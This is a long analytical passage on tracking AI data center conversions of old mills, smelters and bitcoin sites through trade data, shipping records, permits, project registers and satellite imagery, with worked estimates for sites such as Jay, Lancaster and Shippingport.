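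A new American import rule may make old substations more valuable. On August 26, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that allows the Department of Energy to block certain grid equipment from China and other countries. The department must issue detailed rules by December 24, according to Orrick's *Executive Order Restricts U.S. Imports of Certain Bulk-Power System Equipment* (2026). The order does not cover distribution networks or transmission below 69,000 volts, according to Morgan Lewis' *Bulk-Power System Executive Order Adds a New Grid Supply Chain Compliance Layer* (2026). It therefore seems to exempt the medium-voltage transformers near the data halls, but perhaps not the ones in the substation.

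Wood Mackenzie analyst Ben Boucher expects data centers to suffer most, because they have been buying Chinese transformers of 100 MVA and more to shorten the wait, while utilities have mostly avoided them. He also warns that it is unclear how far, if at all, the order applies to data centers. If the department interprets it broadly, developers who build on empty land will lose a fast supplier, and those who already have working transformers will gain an advantage. American buyers would also turn to other countries, which would change the import statistics for reasons unrelated to any one site.

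### What the customs codes count

Most countries use the same first six digits in their customs codes, and each can add more. For each code, national trade statistics give the value, the partner country and often the number of units, but not the companies involved.

The U.S. Census Bureau's export schedule classifies transformers by type and by size in kilovolt-amperes (1,000 kVA is 1 MVA). A 3-MVA distribution transformer falls under 8504.22 if it is filled with insulating liquid and under 8504.34 if it is dry, a type some owners prefer indoors. An 80-MVA power transformer falls under 8504.23. The schedule also covers diesel generators and lists computers under heading 8471.

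The US International Trade Commission's *Electrical Machinery and Equipment and Parts Thereof* is the official import tariff for fiber and batteries. Commercial copies of the tariff cover switchgear (Credlix's *Custom Duty Rate for HTS Code 8535*), heat exchangers (TariffLens' *8419.50.50.00* (2026)) and refrigerating equipment (TariffLens' *8418.99.80.05* (2026)).

| Equipment | Customs code | What else falls under it |
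|---|---|---|
| Liquid-filled transformers up to 650 kVA | 8504.21 | Small units for homes and shops |
| Liquid-filled transformers, 650–10,000 kVA | 8504.22 | Units for utilities, factories and solar farms |
| Liquid-filled transformers over 10,000 kVA | 8504.23 | Units for power plants and the grid |
| Dry transformers over 500 kVA | 8504.34 | Units for hospitals, towers and factories |
| Switches and breakers over 1,000 volts | 8535 | Fuses and lightning arresters |
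| Switchgear in panels and cabinets | 8537 | Control panels for factory machines |
| Chillers | 8418 | Refrigerators, freezers and heat pumps |
| Heat exchangers | 8419.50 | Units for refineries and chemical plants |
| Diesel generators over 375 kVA | 8502.13 | Backup for hospitals, mines and ships |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 8507.60 | Batteries for cars and phones |
| Fiber-optic cable | 8544.70 | Cable for telephone and internet companies |
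| Servers | 8471 | Laptops and desktop computers |

None of these codes is specific to data centers, let alone to AI. Liquid cooling is especially hard to find because a coolant distribution unit combines several kinds of equipment, so two importers might reasonably declare similar units under different codes. Chillers have a narrower code within 8418, but supermarkets and office towers buy them too.

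Extra digits in a tariff code help in a few cases. According to Wove's copy of the tariff, the US divides imported transformers above 10,000 kVA into three groups, with breaks at 59,999 and 100,000 kVA, so an 80-MVA unit falls in the middle group. US import statistics also have a separate code for complete battery storage systems, which an owner might install to smooth the jumps in an AI cluster's load. Units of quantity can mislead, however, because the tariff measures fiber cable in fiber meters, the cable's length multiplied by the number of fibers inside. One kilometer of cable with 864 fibers counts as 864,000 fiber meters, so a large figure may represent a short length of cable.

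### One conversion against a year of imports

A conversion with 100 megawatts of IT load and a peak PUE of 1.2 draws 120 megawatts, or about 126.3 MVA after the usual 5 percent allowance. If the owner keeps the substation and installs new 3-MVA distribution transformers, the site needs at least 43 of them (126.3 ÷ 3 = 42.1, rounded up). Two complete supply paths would take 86.

American net imports under 8504.22 came to $956 million in 2023, according to OEC's *850422 (Harmonized System 1992 for 6-digit)*, a page on a website that charts trade statistics. Net imports are imports minus exports, so total imports were somewhat higher. Suppose each transformer costs $150,000, an assumed round figure. Then:

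43 × $150,000 = $6.45 million, or 0.7% of the year's net imports

86 × $150,000 = $12.9 million, or 1.3%

Doubling the price would double the shares, but they would still be small. The actual trace in the trade data would probably be even smaller, because American factories make half of the country's distribution transformers and the owner might buy from one of them.

Monthly figures would help a little. Net imports under this code averaged about $80 million a month in 2023, so all 43 transformers would add about 8 percent if they arrived in the same month. Ordinary variation easily hides an increase of that size. Imports under the code for the largest transformers differed by 86 percent between July 2019 and July 2020, according to *HTS Code*, a page from Datamyne, which sells trade records.

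An order is most likely to show up in the Census Bureau's figures for imports by state of destination. A state like Kentucky might account for 1.5 percent of the national total, or about $14 million a year under this code. An order worth $6.45 million would then be almost half a normal year's imports and should be easy to see. But it would look the same as a utility's order for a few new neighborhoods or a car factory's order for a new paint shop. The state on the customs form may also be where a distributor has its warehouse rather than where the equipment is installed. A jump in a state's figures is therefore most useful for estimating when equipment arrived at a site that someone already suspects.

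For comparison, suppose the same owner had no usable substation and bought three 80-MVA power transformers, including a spare, for $4 million each. The $12 million total would be 0.6 percent of the $1.89 billion in net imports that OEC's *850423 (Harmonized System 1992 for 6-digit)* shows for 2023, so even these large transformers would be hard to see in the national totals. Those totals are also growing. *HTS 8504.23.00*, from the tariff website Base, gives imports of $322.7 million for January 2026, about three times Datamyne's figure for July 2020. Much of that growth comes from higher prices, but one site's order would still be a smaller share of the total than in 2020.

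Computers cost far more than transformers. At the $29 million a megawatt that IREN paid for its Microsoft contract, 100 megawatts of computers and networking would cost $2.9 billion, about 450 times as much as the 43 transformers. The US imports so many computers that even this might not stand out, but it could in a smaller country. HIVE's plan for about 140 racks at Boden in Sweden implies roughly 20 megawatts and, at IREN's price, nearly $600 million of equipment. If it arrived within a month or two, Swedish computer imports might rise visibly. The statistics would not show that the equipment went to Boden, but a reader who knew of HIVE's plan could make a good guess.

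### Names on bills of lading

A bill of lading can connect a shipment to a company. TradeInt's *China Export Data for Large Liquid Dielectric Transformers Under HS Code 850423* (2026), a page from a company that sells such data, lists the exporter, importer, value, weight, quantity and ports among the contents of full records for large transformers. Datamyne counted only 116 suppliers that had sent large transformers to the US in twelve months, few enough that one person could read through all their shipments. Hyosung and Hyundai of South Korea were among the biggest. A power transformer is also too heavy to share a container with other goods, so it should be fairly easy to pick out.

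Whether the public can see these records depends on the country. The US releases the cargo lists of arriving ships, which data companies sell in searchable form, but not those for goods that arrive by truck, train or plane. India and several Latin American countries have also been sources of shipment-level records, while customs agencies in the European Union generally keep traders' names confidential. Export records from another country may reveal a buyer in a country that publishes nothing itself. For example, TradeInt's Chinese records name exporters such as Siemens Energy's transformer factory in Wuhan and list shipments to Kazakhstan, Indonesia and India.

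The restriction to ships is a serious problem for an American conversion. Mexico supplies 34 percent of US transformer imports by value, according to the Climate Leadership Council, and most of these presumably come by land. Mexico's share is probably higher for the size that conversions need. It was the top net exporter of that size (code 8504.22) in 2023, at $593 million, according to OEC, and the council reports that about 95 percent of Mexico's transformer exports go to the US. If that percentage holds for this size, Mexico supplied about $560 million, more than half of America's net imports. Domestic factories make half of all distribution transformers, so perhaps only a fifth of those that American buyers receive come by sea. The large units from South Korea do come by ship, but a site that keeps its substation may not need one.

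AI servers are also hard to trace. They are valuable enough to send by air, and manufacturers assemble many of them in Mexico and truck them north. A search of ship records could therefore find the steel racks for a data hall but miss all of its chips.

Even when a shipment comes by sea, the importer can ask American customs to keep its name and address confidential for two years, and can renew the request. Other buyers' names don't appear because the form lists a distributor, an electrical contractor or a freight company as the recipient. The description of the goods may be only a few words, such as "electrical equipment".

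Shipment records have revealed sales of AI hardware. In October 2024, Bloomberg News used them to report that an Indian drug company had exported more than 1,000 advanced Dell servers to Russia. The trade stood out because it was worth about $300 million and a drug company is an unusual seller of servers. Few site conversions will be as easy to spot. When a data center company receives ordinary servers, researchers have no reason to single out that shipment, and if the recipient is a trading company, the record doesn't show which building the servers went to.

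### What suppliers and buyers disclose

Customs agencies record equipment when it arrives, which may be two years after the order. Publicly traded suppliers can reveal orders sooner because they report their backlogs as well as their sales to investors. In October 2026 Hubbell, an American maker of electrical equipment, reported that data center purchases were up 80 percent since 2025 (Penrod, 2026, *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*). Siemens Energy has a record backlog of roughly €136 billion, and GE Vernova had orders and reservations for 100 gigawatts of gas turbines in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*.

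These figures are good evidence that data centers as a whole are buying more, but they don't separate conversions from new sites and rarely include customers' names. The backlogs may also overstate demand. The Next Web notes that some buyers reserve capacity with several suppliers and keep whichever slot comes first. Large orders from unnamed developers at three manufacturers might therefore all be for one project.

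Some developers buy factory slots before they have settled on a location, pv magazine reports, and Driver describes one who ordered transformers before signing a lease. Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the Microsoft agreement they will serve, according to Global Data Center Hub. A developer who acquires an old mill could send equipment there that it had ordered for another site, so the order date doesn't establish when the conversion began.

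Lead times are more useful for checking an owner's schedule. IREN was buying backup generators for Prince George in August 2025. With a 100-week lead time, a large generator ordered that month would arrive in mid-2027. If generators appeared there much earlier, IREN probably ordered them before August, chose smaller ones or took over another buyer's order. An owner who promises a hall with full backup power within a year must already have generators on order or know where to find some.

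Buyers' own announcements can be far more specific. IREN's announcement of its March 2026 processor order, for instance, named both sites and gave an installation deadline. Listed companies have good reason to publicize such orders, since investors value AI contracts, but less reason to mention transformers. Electrical infrastructure makes up less than 10 percent of a data center's total cost, according to Tom's Hardware, so companies often include it in a general line for construction. A privately held owner may announce neither, and the first public document about its conversion could be a permit application.

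## Which permits and filings does a conversion leave in local records?

An owner who only swaps bitcoin machines for AI servers may need no more than an electrical permit. Anyone who rebuilds a hall or puts up a new one needs permission from several offices, and in the United States most of the paperwork is public. The table lists the usual filings in rough chronological order. None of them normally requires the owner to state that the computers will run AI, though some owners do.

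| Filing | What triggers it | What an outsider can learn | Online in the US? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deed | Sale of the land | Buyer, acreage, sometimes price | Usually, from the county |
| Rezoning or site plan | A new use or building, if the town has zoning | Layout, building sizes, noise studies | Often, in meeting papers |
| Tax abatement | A request from the owner | Promised investment, jobs and dates | Often, in meeting papers |
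| Demolition and asbestos notices | Knocking down a building | Which buildings will go, and when | Varies |
| Cleanup filings | Known or suspected pollution | Pollutants, boundaries, planned use | Usually, from the state |
| Stormwater permit | Disturbing an acre or more of ground | Area, start date, operator | Usually, from the state |
| Building and electrical permits | Construction, rewiring, new cooling equipment | Cost, contractor, size of the electrical supply | In most cities, fewer rural counties |
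| Air permit | Generators, turbines, fuel cells | Number, size and fuel of the machines | Usually, from the state |
| Certificate of occupancy | A finished building or a change of use | When a hall is ready for use | As for building permits |

### Land, zoning and taxes

JGT2 Redevelopment bought the former Androscoggin paper mill in Jay, Maine, on December 14, 2023, according to Sun Journal (2025). Nobody could have inferred a data center from that sale. Tony McDonald, one of JGT2's four principals, explained in The Maine Monitor's *Jay Select Board approves town meeting warrant, backs data center plan* that the owners turned to computing only after another company dropped its plan to make wood panels there.

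A deed also names the buyer, but the buyer is often a company that exists to hold one property. The applicant for a data center in a former printing plant in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, is Greenfield Road Owner, LLC. Some states, including Texas, do not require the parties to disclose the price. A bitcoin miner that converts its own site leaves no deed, because it already owns or leases the land.

A project on an empty field often needs a rezoning next, which brings public hearings and is probably the best early warning neighbors get. An old factory can usually skip this because its land is already zoned industrial. Jay, an extreme case, has no land-use rules that would trigger a review, so the data center there needs no local approval. The developers wrote in the Bangor Daily News that they had not asked for any zoning or rule changes, or for public money. An old site can still face review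 if the town writes a new law for data centers, as Massena is doing, or if the project includes a new building, which usually needs a site plan even where the use is already legal.

Tax agreements can be more informative than zoning papers because a local government wants specific promises in return for lost revenue. They may include a minimum investment, a number of jobs and a date for each phase. Epoch AI, a research group that maps large AI data centers, lists one such agreement in its *Methodology* as a source for the Goodnight site in Texas. The developers at Jay wanted no special tax breaks, The Maine Monitor reported, so they left no such agreement. Such agreements may soon become rarer in Maine, where a panel recommended rules in early December 2026 that would remove several incentives developers often seek (Shepherd, 2026, *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do*).

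Even without a tax deal, an owner may disclose a lot at a town meeting. In March 2026 McDonald asked Jay's select board for a letter of support because a bill in the state legislature would have temporarily stopped agencies from approving data centers of 20 megawatts or more. He told the board that the data center would draw no more than 25 megawatts from the grid on cloudy days, when its solar panels produced little, and that the mill's connection could supply 82 megawatts. He also said the cooling system would need about 300,000 gallons of river water a day to replace what evaporated.

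The water figure allows a rough check on the power. It equals about 13.1 kilograms a second, and evaporating one kilogram absorbs about 2.4 megajoules of heat:

13.1 × 2.4 = about 31 megawatts

That is close to the 25 megawatts of grid power and far below the 150 megawatts of solar capacity that McDonald also described. The site could use more power if dry coolers removed some of the heat, but the figures suggest a fairly small data center.

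### Demolition and cleanup

A developer on a former industrial site needs some permits that a developer on farmland does not. At Jay, JGT2 told the board that it had removed asbestos and demolished about 425,000 square feet of obsolete buildings. It had a contract to strip the remaining buildings by January 1, 2027, and had already shipped the paper machines to Pakistan. Federal rules generally require an owner to notify regulators at least ten working days before demolishing an industrial building, whether or not it contains asbestos. These notices give dates, but they don't show that a conversion is planned, because a company that only wants the scrap metal has to file them too.

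The pot linings in aluminum smelters absorb fluoride and form cyanide over years of use, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classes the spent linings as hazardous waste. An owner who dismantles a potline has to document each load of linings that leaves the site on a form called a manifest, which the EPA makes public about 90 days after the waste arrives. A series of these shipments from an idle smelter would show that the owner does not expect to make aluminum there again. The shipments would not show how the site will be used next, and they could happen years before a data center company buys the land.

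Cleanup notices are among the few routine filings likely to mention AI. When a developer in Pennsylvania starts a voluntary cleanup, it files a notice of intent that describes the future use of the land, since the standard for clean soil depends partly on that use. In March 2026, a notice for a polluted 56-acre site in Springdale, near Pittsburgh, gave the planned use as the "Springdale A.I. Data Center", according to PA Environment Daily (2026).

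States sometimes gather the records of a prominent site in one place. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Site Facts*, a page on the former Homer City coal plant, includes groundwater reports, letters about ash disposal and decisions to shrink the area under a waste permit. Those decisions matter because land has to come out of a waste permit before anyone can easily build on it. Buyers also have reason to study these files. Dubrowsky (2026), an insurance broker, warns in *Data Center Boom Reshapes Approach to Environmental Risk* that developers who choose old industrial sites for their power also take on environmental liabilities.

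Some of an old site's permits are worth keeping. Maine's environmental regulator transferred the Jay mill's permits to JGT2, the Sun Journal reported. The site still has a wastewater treatment plant and a working landfill, and JGT2 planned to restart the mill's power plant, according to a State of Maine license document. A transfer is quicker than a new application and attracts less attention. It also makes the records harder to interpret, because a permit in a data center developer's name may cover only old paper-mill equipment.

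### Stormwater, building and electrical permits

Construction that disturbs an acre or more of land generally needs a federal or state stormwater permit. The permit form gives the area, the operator and an expected start date, usually with a map. A new hall on an old site will almost certainly need a permit, while a refit inside an existing building may not disturb any soil. Pennsylvania's Department of Environmental Protection lists stormwater permits among the three most common types for data centers, along with permits for fuel tanks and air pollution.

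Building permits come next, usually from a city or county. They list the owner, the contractor, the floor area and the estimated cost of the work. For a conversion inside an old hall, the electrical and mechanical permits are more useful. The electrical plans for a 25-megawatt IT load have to show at least seven circuits of 5,000 amperes, and few warehouses or light factories need nearly that much power. The mechanical permits give chiller capacity in tons of refrigeration, each about 3.5 kilowatts, so removing 25 megawatts of heat takes roughly 7,100 tons.

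Cooling-water figures in permits can also help estimate a data center's computing capacity. Epoch AI found a permit document for a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, that listed the cooling towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons a minute corresponds to one cooling-tower ton, or about 4.4 kilowatts of heat. The towers can therefore remove around 212 megawatts of heat, which limits how much power the computers they serve can use.

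Detailed drawings are often unavailable because many states let officials withhold floor plans and electrical diagrams for security reasons. The public summary may then be a single line, such as "interior alterations" with a dollar figure. That figure can still help identify a conversion, since an ordinary office refit costs far less than the $90 million Riot expected to spend on its first 25 megawatts at Rockdale.

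### How an air permit gives away the generators

Air permits usually contain the best figures. A data center's computers emit nothing, but its diesel generators do, and the consultancy ALL4's *Data Center Webinar* (2025) explains that the engines drive the whole permitting process. Regulators need to know the most a site could emit in a year, which they can estimate as:

yearly emissions = number of generators × power of each × emissions per kilowatt-hour × hours of use

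An applicant has to disclose the number and size of the generators it wants. In January 2026, for example, Pennsylvania approved 176 backup diesel generators of 3.25 megawatts each for an AI data center at the Lancaster printing plant (PA Environment Daily, 2026). Together they can produce 572 megawatts.

If each of the 176 Lancaster generators emits 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, the usual limit for large emergency diesels without extra controls, running them all for 500 hours would release about 1,830 metric tons. Many areas treat a site as a major polluter, with much stricter rules, once it could emit 100 US tons (about 91 metric tons) a year. The generators would reach that threshold after 25 hours each. Applicants can stay below it by accepting a cap on running hours or by fitting catalysts to the exhausts, and regulators then call the site a synthetic minor source.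 The cap is public, and a very low one confirms that the generators are for emergencies rather than daily power.

Estimating IT load from generator capacity is less certain. Bajarin's rule of thumb was that data centers often install backup equal to 1.2 to 2 times the IT load, so dividing total generator capacity by 2 and by 1.2 gives a range. The table applies this to the Lancaster permit and two others. Maryland Department of the Environment's *Response to Comments* covers a campus in Frederick on the former Eastalco aluminum smelter site. A Pennsylvania DEP notice covers an Amazon expansion in Salem Township, which is not a conversion, but the notice has unusually clear labels.

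| Site | Backup generators | Total | Implied IT load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, former printing plant | 176 of 3.25 MW | 572 MW | 286–477 MW |
| Frederick, former smelter | 168 of 3 MW | 504 MW | 252–420 MW |
| Salem Township, addition only | 48 of 2.75 MW | 132 MW | 66–110 MW |

Amazon's notice lists 48 "critical" generators, four smaller "house" units and one auxiliary. The critical ones presumably serve the computers and their cooling, and the house units serve offices, lighting and other building systems. The notice describes the 48 as additional, so anyone who read it alone would miss the generators Amazon already had permission for. Large campuses often get their permits in stages like this.

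### Why backup can understate the computers

The range in the table is for an owner who wants to keep everything running when the grid fails. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes far below a site's peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. A training run saves its progress at intervals, so an owner may decide that occasionally losing an hour of work costs less than buying hundreds of generators. The owner might back up only the storage, the network and enough cooling to shut down safely. For a site with 200 megawatts of computers and generators for a quarter of them, the method would give an estimate of only 25 to 42 megawatts. For an air-cooled bitcoin hall with no generators, it would give zero.

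When a site has its own power plant, the reader of a permit has to check what each machine is for before adding up the megawatts. One Pennsylvania DEP review of a large gas plant lists twelve emergency engines with a combined capacity of 27 megawatts. These engines serve the power plant, so their capacity doesn't indicate the size of the data halls it will supply. At Vineland, New Jersey, the data center company DataOne once proposed 32 gas engines, five of them for backup, and six emergency diesels, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center makes case for on-site power generation during 6-hour hearing*. Someone counting only the diesels would have missed nearly all of the site's power.

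Fuel tank permits offer a partial check on the number of generators at a site. A 3.25-megawatt diesel generator burns roughly 850 liters an hour at full load, or about 20,000 liters a day. If an owner applies to store ten times as much fuel as the known generators would use in a day, it may be preparing for a long outage or planning to add generators.

Pennsylvania may soon have a better source than permits, which only describe what a site's owner may install. Its 2026 executive order on large data centers strictly limits backup generators and requires annual public reports on energy and water use, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Dividing a site's reported annual energy use by 8,760 hours would give the average power it actually used.

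### Shippingport and the order of events

Permit notices can appear after a developer announces groundbreaking. Aligned Data Centers plans a 2-gigawatt campus in Shippingport, Pennsylvania, beside the closed Bruce Mansfield coal plant. Frontier Group, an industrial redeveloper, bought the plant and hundreds of acres around it in 2022, according to TribLive. On September 10, 2026, Aligned announced that it would break ground (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, *A massive data center breaks ground near former coal plant campus*, 2026). The state published its plan to approve the air permit on October 31 in the *Pennsylvania Bulletin*, its weekly gazette, which is free online.

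A developer can often clear and grade land under a stormwater permit while it waits for an air permit to install equipment that pollutes the air, so work may have begun even if local records show no air permit.

The Shippingport application is also unusual because it covers the main power supply. Aligned wants to generate its own electricity with solid oxide fuel cells, which react natural gas with oxygen instead of burning it, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *DEP Ready to OK Gas Fuel Cells* (2026). If the 2 gigawatts describes the whole facility, Epoch AI's usual peak PUE of 1.4 for such developers implies an IT load of about 1,430 megawatts. TribLive had earlier reported a plan to start with two gas-based generators, but that description of the equipment is now outdated.

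At a state public hearing on December 3, many speakers opposed the permit, while building unions and economic development officials supported it (Jad, 2026, *As residents worry about emissions*). Hearings like this can add details that are not in the application, because residents ask about noise, traffic and water, and the developer's staff often answer on the record.

An owner might also install equipment without a permit. Floodlight's *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'* reported 62 gas generators at DataOne's Vineland site in 2026. New Jersey's regulator confirmed that it had issued no permits for generators there and had no applications under review. DataOne had withdrawn its earlier application in May. A search of the permit files that summer would have suggested that the site had no generators, although at least 45 were running.

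Trailers and temporary machines make such gaps more likely. Under JGT2's air license, Maine DEP's *Departmental Findings of Fact and Order*, an engine counts as portable only if it stays in one place for no more than 12 months. Many American rules make a similar distinction, and owners and regulators can disagree about how to classify a machine, as they did over xAI's turbines in Memphis.

### What the Jay applications add

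Another reason Jay's own air license is easy to misread is that an old mill in Maine will normally have a file going back decades. The state has licensed both large and small sources of air pollution since the early 1970s, according to Maine DEP's *General Air Emission License Information* (1997). The useful documents are the recent changes to the license.

In an April 2026 letter, Governor Janet Mills told the legislature that the $550 million data center project at the former paper mill in Jay, Maine, was under contract and had received several permits (State of Maine, 2026). By June the project was on hold and Sentinel Data Centers, its planned operator, had pulled out (Connecticut Public, *Developer halts plans for data center at former Jay paper mill*, 2026). The permits remained on record, so someone who found them in July could easily have counted Jay as an active project.

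JGT2 revived the plan on November 9 with new applications to the state (Valigra 2026, *Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill*). *Former Jay paper mill again eyed for data center* (McGuire 2026) reports that they concern computing equipment, a new sewer and backup power. Because they mention computing equipment, they are much more informative than the earlier demolition work. Outsiders should eventually be able to count the backup generators and compare the number with McDonald's 25 megawatts.

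Within a day of the applications, Governor-elect Hannah Pingree said Jay should not be a "testing ground" for data centers (Valigra, 2026, *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*). JGT2 then arranged an open house for December 10, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay Select Board updated on plans for three large-scale projects*. The public reports don't make clear whether a new operator has replaced Sentinel. An owner may apply for permits before it has a tenant and use them to attract one.

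### When a hall is ready

A certificate of occupancy is usually the last local filing. An inspector issues it when a building is safe to use, and the owner needs a new one if the building's class of use changes. Most American building codes put factories and data centers in different classes, so someone who converts a paper mill hall will probably need a new certificate even if the walls stay. A bitcoin mine may already be in the right class, in which case its owner can replace the machines without a new certificate.

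Large sites often get temporary occupancy certificates hall by hall, which can date each phase to within a few weeks. However, the date on a certificate is when people may start using the building. Computers may arrive later, and technicians sometimes test them earlier under a temporary approval.

### Texas's register of building projects

Texas has an unusually useful public register of construction projects because state law requires new and renovated buildings to be accessible to people with disabilities. Under chapter 469 of the Texas Government Code, the designer of any project with an estimated construction cost of $50,000 or more must submit the plans to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation for review, within 20 days of issuing them and before construction begins. Any serious data center conversion costs far more than that. Texas counties have little power to zone land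 or enforce building codes, so this may be the only construction record for a rural site.

One entry shows what the register contains. On May 26, 2026 someone registered a project called "EDCAUS11" in Cedar Creek, near Austin (Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026)). The page gives the following details:

- the address, the owner (Burr Computer Environment Inc) and the design firm
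- a cost of $700 million and a floor area of 730,000 square feet
- a start date of June 30, 2026 and a completion date of December 31, 2028
- the type of work, which is new construction, and a short description that includes the words "data center"
- the tenant, which is "Not Assigned"

The "AUS" in the code name is Austin's airport code. Data center operators often name their sites after the nearest airport, so this is probably some operator's eleventh building or site in the area. A search for the same prefix might find the others. Owners can choose an obscure project title, but the department now also requires limited-liability owners to upload ownership and company formation papers, and treats false information as a violation.

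A $300 million project in Floydada, a small town in the Texas Panhandle region, is registered as "CONFIDENTIAL DATA CENTER". Zabalist's *CONFIDENTIAL DATA CENTER* lists the owner as Amazon Data Services. Zabalist, a website that republishes the state's records, also links Amazon to other registrations in Floydada and Boling. Searching the register by owner, address or design firm can get around an uninformative title. Gensler designed both the Floydada and Cedar Creek buildings, but the firm is so large that this is weak evidence of a link between the two projects.

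The register gives less warning than an air permit. Amazon registered the Floydada project 12 days before the planned start, and the Cedar Creek owner registered five weeks ahead. In Karthaus Township, Pennsylvania, regulators took almost seven months to approve 15 gas generators for a "computing center", and the application date was public (The Energy Mag's *Pennsylvania Approves 15 On-Site Gas Generators Backing AI Data Center in Clearfield* (2026)). The Texas dates are only the owner's plans, and they don't update automatically if work stops.

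The registered cost gives a rough idea of a project's size. Epoch AI assumes about $12 million of construction for each megawatt of IT load, so $700 million would pay for about 58 megawatts. That is probably too low for a building of 730,000 square feet, perhaps because the registered cost leaves out electrical and cooling equipment that the owner buys separately. For a conversion, the most useful field may be the type of work, which distinguishes a renovation from new construction. Riot's work at Rockdale is also in this register.

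### China's approvals and tenders

Chinese records can give more detail about the computers than American ones. A company that invests in a large project in China has to register it with the local government or get the government's approval, and provincial websites publish many of these registrations and approvals. An entry typically gives the project's name, location, scale and total investment. State-owned companies generally have to invite public bids for big purchases, and a tender for computing equipment may specify the model and number of servers, which no ordinary building permit does.

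In July 2025 Bloomberg News used investment approvals, tender documents and company filings to study data centers in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in western China. It found plans to use more than 115,000 Nvidia chips at about three dozen sites, even though the United States had banned the export of those models to China. Bloomberg could not confirm that the operators had obtained the chips. These were mostly new projects in the desert, but the same kinds of records should exist for a Chinese factory conversion.

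The best-known Chinese example on old steel land predates the AI boom. Baosight Software, an affiliate of the steelmaker Baosteel, built a large data center on the site of Baosteel's former Luojing mill in Shanghai during the 2010s. Baosight is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange and has raised money for later phases, so its investor filings are probably a better source on the site than the local approvals. An outsider can also use them to date the data center without any record from the mill, but not to establish how much of it now runs AI.

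Tenders have become less reliable as evidence as the subject has grown more sensitive. A company can invite selected bidders privately, buy through an affiliate or describe the goods as "computing services". Officials can also take notices down, so researchers usually save copies of useful ones.

### Europe, and where records are closed

In England, an old factory usually needs planning permission for a substantial new building, and local councils put the applications online, often with full drawings and noise studies. Across the European Union, a site generally needs an environmental permit if its engines and boilers can together burn fuel at a rate of 50 megawatts or more. A diesel generator turns about 40 percent of its fuel energy into electricity, so generators with a total output of about 20 megawatts would reach that threshold. HIVE would probably exceed it if it installed enough generators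 to back up all the computers it plans for Boden. Sweden gives the public a broad right to see official documents, so an outsider could ask for the permit application.

European data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT load must report their energy and water use to an EU database, but the EU publishes totals rather than figures for each site.

Many governments publish much less. The Gulf states are building some of the world's largest AI data centers and appear to have no public permit files comparable to those in Pennsylvania or Texas. American records also have gaps. Some rural counties keep permits only on paper, and Epoch AI notes that online publication varies by local government. Officials may sign confidentiality agreements with developers before any application exists, and companies can ask regulators to black out details as trade secrets.

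On federal land at Paducah, a developer deals mainly with the Department of Energy as landlord, so the lease and any federal environmental review matter more than county zoning. DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say* used other agencies' land files to count 35 proposals, 17 of them for data center campuses.

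## What can satellites and aircraft see of the work?

Where permit files are closed, as in the Gulf states, an outsider can still buy satellite images. Most of these images record reflected sunlight and show only the outside of a building. They are good for following construction and counting cooling equipment, and heat-sensing cameras can sometimes show whether that equipment is running. But conversions are harder to follow than new sites, because the owner may keep the old substation and roof and do most of the work indoors.

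### What the equipment looks like from above

Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images in which each pixel covers a square of ground 10 meters wide, which is enough to show when a developer clears land or finishes a large roof. Recognizing a data center's equipment takes pixels of 50 centimeters or less, according to the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 guide *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and a recent, sharp image of one site can cost several thousand dollars.

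Identifying cooling fans requires the sharpest images. A fan on a large cooling tower may be 5.5 meters across, which is 11 pixels at 50 centimeters per pixel but about half a pixel at 10 meters per pixel. The fans on an air-cooled chiller are often less than a meter across, so at 50 centimeters per pixel each one covers a pixel or two and blurs into its neighbors. Epoch AI prefers images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less for counting fans.

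| Feature | Appearance from above | Pixel size needed | At a converted site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared land or a new roof | A change of color and outline | 10 m | Only if the owner builds a new hall |
| Substation | A gray lot with steel frames, boxes and cables | 50 cm | Usually there already |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fans | 50 cm | A mill may have old ones |
| Air-cooled chillers and dry coolers | Long boxes in rows with many small fans | 30 cm to count the fans | Usually new at a smelter; some bitcoin mines have dry coolers |
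| Backup generators | Thin, pale boxes in rows beside the hall, without fans on top | 50 cm | Usually new |
| Gas turbines | Larger units with round exhaust stacks and square air inlets | 50 cm | Usually new |

Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together, because the combination distinguishes an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory. The Federation of American Scientists adds that a big building with nothing around it but trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse. That rule could mislead at a converted paper mill, where the old loading bays may still be there.

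Sites also look different from country to country. Substations in China and the United Arab Emirates are often inside buildings. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors in every country. Aircraft and drones can help because they fly low enough to photograph the sides of a building as well as the roof. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that a government that wants to hide a site can refuse permission to fly over it but cannot keep satellites away.

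### What an old site hides

The Federation of American Scientists lists the visible stages of a new data center as clearing, layout, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, outdoor power and cooling equipment, and commissioning, when engineers test and start the systems. A new hall on old industrial land goes through all of these stages, often after an equally visible demolition. At a rebuilt hall, almost nothing is visible until the outdoor equipment arrives. If the owner only swaps bitcoin machines for AI servers, delivery trucks and a pile of discarded racks may be the only visible signs.

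The indoor work includes the racks, pipes, coolant distribution units, batteries, computers and most of the switchgear. If an image of a new hall is taken before the roof goes on, marks in the foundations can show where the rows of racks will stand, which gives a rough idea of capacity. This method doesn't work for an old hall because the roof is already in place when the conversion begins.

When the owner keeps an old roof, such as that of a 1960s potroom, analysts also have no recent completion date from which to estimate when the building began running as a data center. In *Google Omaha*, an entry on a new site in Nebraska, Epoch AI judged that the first building was running six months after its roof was complete, and the second after eight. Reusing the substation removes another common sign, although an owner who needs more power may add a transformer, which would show up in a comparison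 with an image from before the sale.

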